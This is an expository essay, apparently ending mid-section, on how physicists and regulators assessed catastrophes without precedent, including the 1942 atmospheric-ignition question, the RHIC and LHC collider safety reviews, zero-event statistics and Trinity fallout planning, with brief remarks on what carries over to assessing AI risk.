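# How institutions have prepared for catastrophes without precedent, and what carries over to AI

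## What an unprecedented catastrophe is and why ordinary planning fails

An unprecedented catastrophe is a large-scale disaster of a kind that has never occurred, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Institutions have had to prepare for several since the 1940s. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project had to consider whether their weapon might ignite the atmosphere. NASA quarantined the first rocks from the Moon in case they carried living organisms. A few years later, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different species. In 2026, AI developers and governments face the same lack of past cases with AI systems whose capabilities nobody has yet tested.

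A catastrophe can be very large without being unprecedented, and the law has mostly dealt with size. The US Congress passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which, as Pielke recounts in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), ordered the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment. The Act covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, also discusses a numerical test of more than 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 passes that test, and cancer kills about 10 million people every year, yet neither is unprecedented. The report examined supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, and gave AI as its example of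 an "entirely novel" risk.

### How planners handle disasters that recur

Flood planning shows the ordinary method at its best. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs more than 7,500 gauges on American rivers. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that the agency's scientists take each year's highest flow at a gauge and use these peaks to estimate the chance that next year's will reach a given level. The flow with a 1% chance of being reached in any year is the "100-year flood". In the 1960s the US government chose that flood as the basis for its National Flood Insurance Program, as a compromise between protecting the public and regulating too strictly.

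The rest of the planning follows from the estimate. A house on the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, and an insurer can use that figure to set a premium. A council can use the estimate to decide where to forbid building, and an emergency service can use it to decide which streets to practise evacuating.

Even here the method is imprecise when the record is short. For one gauge on the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS could say with 90% confidence only that the 100-year flood lies between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second. Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search*, notes that extreme events are so rare relative to the length of the record that the worst losses are hard to estimate robustly. Climate scientists can partly get around this problem. Weather instrument records cover roughly the last century, but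 Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*, bring together methods for looking beyond them, including finding evidence of older extremes in tree rings and forgotten documents. This works because storms and droughts of that general kind did happen and left traces, but there are no such traces of a runaway AI system to study.

### What a clean record proves

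Statisticians can calculate exactly how much reassurance a planner should take from a long record with no disasters, and it is less than most people expect.

If each trial of an activity carries the same unknown risk p of disaster, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Any higher risk would have produced at least one disaster more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this 3/n bound the rule of three.

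| Safe trials so far (n) | Highest risk per trial that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any risk at all | undefined |
| 1 | 95% | of no use |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A hundred safe trials leave open a risk of 3% per trial, which is enormous for anything that could kill millions. One safe trial excludes only risks above 95%. With no trials, (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for any p, so the data exclude nothing. A regulator relying on counting alone would need about 300 years without the event to show that its yearly risk is below the flood programme's 1%, and about three million years to show that it is below one in a million.

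Doctors often face this problem, because a surgeon with a new technique usually has a short and spotless record. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reviewed published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Applying the rule, they found that the true rate could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another, and they called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique on the basis of any single study. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require the rule for setting an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial participant suffered.

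The 3/n figure is an upper bound and a poor best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, use the example of a hospital that moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without heart monitors and saw no harm. The upper bound is 3%, but they propose 2/(5n) as a fairer single estimate, which gives 0.4%. Like 3/n, that formula fails at n = 0 because it divides by zero. A different school of statistics starts from a prior, a probability that the analyst assigns before seeing data, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for basing it on real knowledge. Priors meant to express ignorance give conflicting answers when no events have been observed, and a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later decision. The paper advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For an activity that nobody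 has tried, there are no data to update the prior, so the final estimate is the prior itself and is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Such a figure is a theory-based estimate: a judgement of risk based on physical or other reasoning, without counting past events.

The calculation also holds only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones, so a hundred uneventful tests of a small device don't establish an upper limit on the risk from one a thousand times more powerful.

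### Deciding without a frequency

Much of government planning relies on knowing how often an event happens. Cost-benefit analysis, the standard way for a regulator to justify a rule, multiplies the harm by its probability. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, points out that this method works when analysts can state the probabilities with reasonable confidence, which they often cannot do for catastrophes. Leaving a catastrophe out of the analysis because its probability is unknown has the same effect as setting that probability to zero.

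RAND faced the same difficulty and chose not to make probabilities its main product. It had low confidence in any figure for the newest risks, including figures from structured surveys of experts, and it thought that a single scale would hide more than it revealed about hazards as different as comets and AI. Instead, it asked of each hazard by what steps the harm could come about, how bad it could get, what people could do at each step, and how good the evidence was. The answers can't be used to set an insurance premium, but they can show at which steps somebody could intervene.

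*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is so unlike anything in the past that inductive methods cannot supply the odds, and that numerical estimates lack the justification policy needs. This is a good objection to anyone who presents a 10% risk as though it came from counting past cases, but an estimate of zero lacks the same evidence. The objection also does not hold for every danger without a precedent, because some estimates can rest on theory, and how much to trust them depends on the theory. For example, the physicists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere could calculate how fast a fireball gains and loses energy.

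### Four situations

Planners who lack a record of past cases do not all lack the same thing. Four situations recur:

- A danger that theory predicts and nobody has seen: in 1942 physicists asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air.
- A known fault with a known date: many computer programs stored the year as two digits, and so would confuse 2000 with 1900 when the Year 2000 arrived.
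- A new member of a known family: the virus behind COVID-19 was new, but two of its relatives among the coronaviruses had already caused the deadly outbreaks of SARS and MERS.
- A harm larger than theory predicted, or different from it: chemists expected industrial gases to thin the world's ozone layer by about 1% a decade, and in 1985 British scientists reported a far greater loss over Antarctica each spring.

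Planners who considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere had a calculation but no data. With the Year 2000 problem, they knew the mechanism and the date, and were unsure only how much would break. COVID-19 is a borderline case because pandemics as a class have a long record. Farber classes pandemics from novel viruses as "extremely rare" and runaway AI as "unprecedented". Planners had no data on this particular virus, which had its own speed and death rate. The ozone hole is the strongest of the four cases against relying on theory. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists expected the damage to appear first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, and to take a decade or longer to show up in their data on total ozone. They had the right cause but were wrong about the location, size and speed of the damage, which only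 continued measurement could have shown them.

### Why a quiet outcome settles so little

If an institution prepares for a new danger and nothing happens, either the preparation worked or the danger was never there. To tell which, we would need to know what would have happened without the preparation, and nobody can observe that.

Evidence should shift belief towards whichever explanation made that evidence more likely. The absence of a disaster is nearly certain whether the danger was real and the preparation adequate or there was no danger at all, so it gives almost no reason to favour one of these explanations over the other. It counts only against a third, that the danger was real and the preparation poor. People seldom reason this way. They see no disaster and conclude that the money was wasted. This mistake is known as the preparedness paradox, because successful preparation leaves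 no disaster to see and so looks unnecessary. Officials can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take credit for stopping something that was never coming.

Better evidence can come from comparable places that did not prepare, from faults that people found and fixed, and from near misses. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, argues that history is only one of the courses that events might have taken, whereas insurers treat past losses as fixed facts. Woo and Johnson build on this in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so an analyst can learn from a real one by modeling how it could have gone worse. They call the worse version a downward counterfactual. Their main example is MERS, where they argue that a planner who had imagined a worse version of the outbreak in 2015 would have been better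 prepared for COVID-19.

That is probably true, though they chose the example after 2020. A planner in 2015 had a long list of near misses and nothing to indicate which one would matter. Somebody must still decide how much worse to make the modelled version, which again requires a theory-based estimate.

### Why surviving cases are a biased sample

The past disasters that planners know about are not a fair sample either. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a rough attempt to count history's great disasters, lists 85 events, nearly all of them wars, famines and epidemics. The rate appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, which the author attributes mostly to better reporting, since people wrote more down and more of what they wrote has survived.

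The historical record is also biased because people can only look back on disasters that humanity survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a giant volcanic eruption that had a 50% chance of happening in some past period and would have left humanity a 10% chance of survival. Out of 1,000 copies of the Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Observers would therefore exist on 550 Earths, and only 50 of those, about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Observers who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor is larger for deadlier events and grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. The paper concludes that the historical record deserves no confidence as a guide to events certain to extinguish humanity.

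The philosopher Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself, since long survival is a sign that deadly events are rare. Suppose an eruption occurs before each generation with probability p, and people survive one with known probability q. If they look back over n generations and find eruptions before a fraction f of them, the probability of that history is proportional to p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn) × q^(fn). The last factor, for having survived every eruption, does not contain p, so it does not affect the estimate of p. The other factors are the same as for tossing a coin of unknown bias, so the best estimate of p is the observed frequency f.

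The disagreement is over whether observers may treat their own existence as evidence, as Thomas does, or must take it as given from the start, as the volcano example does. Thomas's treatment seems sounder, since it uses all the evidence. But the dispute matters much more for volcanoes and asteroids than for new technology. Four billion years of survival include no trials of an atomic bomb or an AI system, and Thomas grants that there is little evidence about novel kinds of catastrophe. Few inventions closely resemble something that already happens in nature, but particle accelerators do, since cosmic rays have long produced violent collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, discuss fears that an accelerator might destroy the planet, and they look for a limit on the rate of such cosmic disasters that does not depend on our own survival.

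Thomas gives another example that applies to case histories. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack has learned almost nothing about the diet, since only living people could be picked. It would be good evidence if the researcher had picked ten people on the diet at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100. Historians of preparation are mostly in the same position as the researcher who starts with 100-year-olds. They study famous episodes, all of which the world survived, so a reckless decision that happened to turn out well can look much like a sound one. Threats that worried nobody and came to nothing left no records. It helps to include the failures and to judge each decision by what people knew at the time.

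### The parts of preparation

Preparing for a danger without precedent has eight parts: estimating the danger, planning for local harm, containing first trials, monitoring, setting limits, making repairs by a deadline, running exercises that rehearse the response to an invented emergency to find faults in the plan, and paying for prevention. No institution did all eight well, and each case shows one part most clearly.

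| Year | Case | Part it shows best |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Physicists ask whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere | Estimating the danger |
| 1945 | The US Army explodes the first atomic bomb in New Mexico | Planning for local harm |
| 1969 | Apollo 11 returns with Moon samples | Containing first trials |
| 1975 | Biologists meet at Asilomar, California, to agree safeguards for recombinant DNA | Containing first trials |
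| 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone loss | Monitoring |
| 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases | Setting limits |
| 2000 | Computer calendars pass 1 January | Repairing by a date |
| 2020 | COVID-19 spreads after years of pandemic plans and rehearsals | Exercising |
| 2026 | AI developers and governments test AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Every part at once |

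The table has no separate row for the need to spend money on prevention, or give something up for it, before a disaster has happened, because that need applies to every row.

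## Calculating the chance of a disaster that has never happened

The physicists who calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were right, but it is harder to judge whether anyone in 1945 had enough reason to trust their answer.

### The worry of 1942

In 1942 a group of physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss a bomb powered by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller warned them that the explosion might heat the surrounding air so much that nuclei of nitrogen, the air's main ingredient, would fuse. Fusion of light nuclei also releases energy, so if the first fusions heated the next layer of air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. The group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke,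 2024). Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought the question serious enough to take a train to Michigan that summer to discuss it with Arthur Compton. Compton led the work on reactors to make plutonium and was the leading expert on how X-rays scatter off electrons, which affects how quickly very hot air cools. He later recalled that they thought more experiments were needed to confirm that no runaway could happen.

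The project continued while the theorists calculated. On 16 July 1945 the US Army exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, in the Trinity test. Enrico Fermi, one of the project's leading physicists, had jokingly taken bets on whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, had expected a quick flash. When the light lasted for seconds, his first thought was that the air had ignited.

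### Energy gained and energy lost

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument a year after Trinity in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). Fusion can spread through hot air only if it produces energy faster than the air loses it. They defined a safety factor as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain, so ignition needs a value below 1.

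The gain comes mainly from nitrogen, because oxygen and the rare gases have more stable nuclei. Two nitrogen nuclei can react to form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which fly apart with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Physicists also give temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. The rate of fusion depends on the cross section, the effective size of one nucleus as a target for another. Nobody had measured it for this reaction, so the three used the physical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and in their most pessimistic version assumed that every collision ended in fusion.

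Anyone can redo the sum for a temperature of 10 MeV. A cubic centimetre of air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei, and at that temperature they meet at an average speed of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second. Multiplying density, cross section and speed gives the rate at which each nucleus fuses:

4 × 10¹⁹ × 2 × 10⁻²⁴ × 1.9 × 10⁹ ≈ 150,000 per second

Each fusion uses two nuclei, so each nucleus contributes half of 17.7 MeV. The gain is then about 1.3 million MeV per second per nucleus.

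The loss comes from the electrons, which in air this hot have separated from their nuclei and move freely. The nuclei share energy quickly with each other but much more slowly with the far lighter electrons, which stay cooler. Whenever a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron emits an X-ray, which carries its energy away because air is transparent to these X-rays. For each temperature of the nuclei, the three calculated how hot the electrons would get by balancing the energy they receive against the energy they radiate.

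At low temperatures the energy loss is far greater than the gain, because nitrogen nuclei repel each other and few collide violently enough to fuse. The gap narrows as the temperature rises, and the safety factor falls to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, where X-rays would remove roughly 2.1 million MeV per second from each nucleus and fusion would supply 1.3 million. The three called this fall disquieting.

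A margin of 1.6 is small when all life on Earth is at stake, but the true margin was larger unless one of the assumptions meant to be pessimistic was not pessimistic enough. The three had chosen to exaggerate the danger at every doubtful point. They assumed that each fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, although other outcomes release less, and that the products deposited their energy on the spot. They also left out several effects that would have reduced the energy available to the air.

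### Heating enough air

A safety factor below 1 would still not have been sufficient for ignition, since the bomb must also heat enough air to get the reaction started. An alpha particle from nitrogen fusion would travel about 57 metres through the hot air before it had shared out its energy. In a much smaller ball of hot air, most alpha particles would escape into the cold air outside. The bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere of about 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV, which takes the following amount of energy:

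1. The sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei.
2. At 10 MeV a nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV (one and a half times the temperature), so the nuclei need 6 × 10³² MeV. The electrons need about a quarter as much again, which brings the total to 7.5 × 10³² MeV.
3. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus in it splits.
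4. Dividing the total by this figure gives 1.5 million kilograms, or 1,500 tonnes.

The Trinity bomb released as much energy as about 20,000 tonnes of TNT, which requires fully fissioning roughly one kilogram of material. Igniting the atmosphere would have taken 1.5 million such bombs exploding at once, even if all their energy had heated the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most 1% of the energy would do so, which raises the requirement to at least 150,000 tonnes of fissioned material.

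They were more worried about hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusion and would waste less of it as radiation. But even if a bomb wasted none of its energy, the 7.5 × 10³² MeV would still equal about 30,000 megatons of TNT, about 600 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961.

In a bigger sphere, X-rays also collide with hot electrons on their way out and on average take energy from them, so the sphere radiates even faster. The three expected this to stop any reaction within a few hundred metres. They added that the shock and radioactive contamination from a fireball of that size might still be catastrophic for the whole world.

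### What the calculation lacked

The main gap was the lack of measured cross sections, without which, Wiescher and Langanke point out, nobody could strictly call ignition impossible before Trinity. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the comparison, but he was right about the extrapolation.

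The gain is proportional to the cross section, so a true value 60% above the assumed 2 barns would have eliminated the margin of 1.6. It would also have weakened the argument about heating a 57-metre sphere, since ignition could then happen at a somewhat lower temperature, but the energy available would still have been a million times too small. The second argument is therefore stronger than the first, although the margin of 1.6 gets most of the attention.

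The three conceded that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the numbers. They found that the nuclei fuse less readily than the geometric cross section had implied. Real fireballs also heat the air to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times lower than a temperature of 10 MeV.

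By then the United States had exploded several more bombs, but the fear remained. Wiescher and Langanke describe new concern about hydrogen bombs and about underwater explosions, because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than the oceans contain. Wiescher told Advanced Science News, in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), that the early testers "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", and that the models turned out to be pretty good.

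### Three in a million

LA-602 gives no probability of ignition. The number usually quoted comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck reported a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the key passages. Compton told Buck it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". According to Buck, he would have refused to proceed if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and "calculation proved the figures slightly less".

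In this account, three in a million is a limit, and the estimated risk is slightly below it. Later writers treated the limit as the estimate. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* when warning of an accidental chain reaction. Bethe replied in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The director of Livermore told the Department of Energy the same in a classified letter. In 2025, press reports on a proposal for AI developers to calculate their own "Compton constant" changed the figure to one in three million, a risk nine times smaller.

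The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure of three in a million, since LA-602 contains nothing from which to derive a probability. Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's article, though he had every reason to if it was wrong. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, and did regard it as roughly the highest risk the project could accept.

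Bethe is the better witness on the physics, and I see no reason to doubt that the real risk was far smaller.

If the article is accurate, Compton had decided in advance what level of risk would require the project to stop. No public body had agreed to that limit. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting later generations.

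### When the argument itself may be wrong

Before the American tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, which included an underwater explosion, the Nobel prizewinner Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe with a different objection. He worried that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what might happen far beyond past experience, and thought that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak. Bridgman was not a nuclear physicist and did not dispute the calculations.

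Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this kind of unease into a formula. A safety report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The total risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report gives a risk of 1 in a billion, 1 in 1,000 such arguments has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if this one is flawed is 1 in 100. The first part of the sum, which covers the case where the argument is sound, is just under 0.000000001. The second, which covers the case where it is flawed, is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

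| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

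Making the report's own figure a thousand times smaller, as in the second row, barely changes the overall estimate, but reducing the chance of a flaw lowers it. For ordinary risks, as in the last row, the correction is negligible.

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. According to one statistical model, the rate might be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

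Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways a risk estimate can go wrong: its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was incomplete, as nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb understood the theory but underestimated the yield because their model left out a reaction. People also make calculation errors when lives are at stake. For example, hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

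One objection is that an unknown flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower. That is correct when the estimate is 50%, but when it is one in a billion, the true risk can hardly be any lower. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism links the two, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and a report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the total risk is still about one in 10 million.

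The risk of disaster if the argument is flawed is hard to estimate because there is rarely any evidence about it. Most flaws are harmless. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had got a cross section wrong, the air would still have been too hard to heat, and ignition would have required several errors in the same direction. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The arguments in LA-602 were not fully independent, because they came from the same three people and relied on the same nuclear physics. The Oak Ridge measurements and the later Livermore work added checks by other people.

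### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

Particle physicists later faced the same question with a new source of evidence. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. In 1999, before it started running, members of the public asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that a physicist who tried to calm these fears seems to have started a new one, about strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it consumed the Earth.

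Brookhaven commissioned a review from Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. It covered the possibilities that a collision might create black holes, create strangelets (small lumps of strange matter), or shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. The reviewers argued that strangelets would be dangerous only if four conditions all held: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to matter, a collider can make them, and they carry negative charge. They thought each condition unlikely.

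The reviewers also had data from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with each other and with other matter for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has destroyed empty space. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk. This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, applied to harmless natural collisions. For strangelets, the reviewers pointed to the Moon, which has survived some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface.

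A clean record is good evidence only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones, and collisions at RHIC differ somewhat from cosmic rays striking the Moon. A strangelet made on the Moon would move fast and might break up before it could do harm, whereas two beams meeting head-on can leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Strangelets from these collisions could be slow, and new stars would sweep them up as they formed. A dangerous one would then convert its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, which limits the risk from RHIC to about one in 500 million per year.

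Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for gaps in this reasoning. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains one of them: strangelets that lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years would decay before reaching a star, yet could survive long enough in a laboratory to be dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues conceded in a revised version that such assumptions remove the limit, but replied that they do not make strangelets any more likely to appear at RHIC, and that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the argument rely more on theory and less on observation.

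Kent also objected to what the physicists had called safe. Dar and colleagues had put the chance of disaster at no more than 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years. With six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths. They had also said the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but their limit allows a better than even chance that it would destroy the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew such remarks and declined to say what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised review.

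The reviews also overlooked the bias that comes from looking back only on disasters humanity survived. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this in 2005, five years after RHIC started running, and used the date the Earth formed to bring the limit below one in a trillion per year. Thomas's argument about survival evidence implies that the reviews had less to correct. Ord and colleagues still use the episode to show that a flawed safety argument can pass expert review. They also count around 30 steps in the supernova calculation. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, far higher than one in 500 million.

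### The Large Hadron Collider review

The reviewers of the next big machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), could learn from these criticisms. A panel found no danger in 2003, and the management of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that runs the LHC, asked for an update before the machine started. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth. The LHC's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth alone has already undergone the equivalent of the whole programme about a hundred thousand times.

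By then most of the concern was about microscopic black holes, and the reviewers took up the difference in speed directly:

- Standard gravitational theory does not allow the LHC to make black holes at all. Some theories with extra dimensions of space do allow it, but physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has yet observed directly.
- If they failed to evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays produced, however fast they were moving, and both are still here.
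- If they were somehow both stable and neutral, they could pass through the Earth, but very dense stars (white dwarfs and neutron stars) would stop them. In the theories where a black hole could consume the Earth quickly, it would destroy such stars quickly too, and astronomers see very old ones.

Each argument is there in case the previous one fails, an approach that follows from the formula. Ord and colleagues praised this structure and agreed that the combined case was much stronger than any single part, but they did not consider it conclusive. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC, the chance of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as this one has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was that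 low.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) goes further and suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the LHC assessment contains an error, which it treats as most of the upper bound on the risk. The bound is valid, but it counts any error as if it meant the end of the world. Ellis and colleagues had shown that a catastrophe would need failures in well-tested physics and also an explanation of why the dense stars survive, so the chance of a catastrophe given an error is surely far below 1. Neither side has calculated how far below. CERN began collisions in 2009 without incident, which the critics had also thought by far the most likely outcome.

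Kent proposed settling the acceptable risk before anyone calculates the actual risk. Kent arrived at a maximum of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, a million times stricter than the supernova limit, by comparing the problem with existing regulatory limits for radiation and giving no weight to future generations. Kent also wanted the research done well before the experiment, and wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked in CERN's own theory division.

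## Fallout plans for the first atomic tests

While some physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the Trinity bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, two of their colleagues studied fallout, a smaller but far more likely danger. An atomic explosion splits nuclei into radioactive fragments called fission products. If the bomb explodes close to the ground, it also sucks up soil, and the fragments stick to the dust, which comes down wherever the wind carries it. Nobody had ever seen fallout from an atomic bomb, but the physics was familiar and the planners had several weeks to act.

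The organisation running the test took precautions against fallout, but only as far as secrecy and the timetable allowed. It also decided how dangerous the test was and who should know.

### The warning

The test site was in a corner of an army bombing range in the New Mexico desert. The planners believed that the nearest homes were 12 miles away and the nearest towns 27 to 30 miles away. At a briefing at Los Alamos in April 1945, General Leslie Groves, the military head of the bomb project, asked first about legal matters. According to *The Trinity Test*, part of a review of Los Alamos records for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, he wanted measurements that would protect the army against damage claims. He ruled out warning ranchers and townspeople in advance because the danger seemed modest in the right weather.

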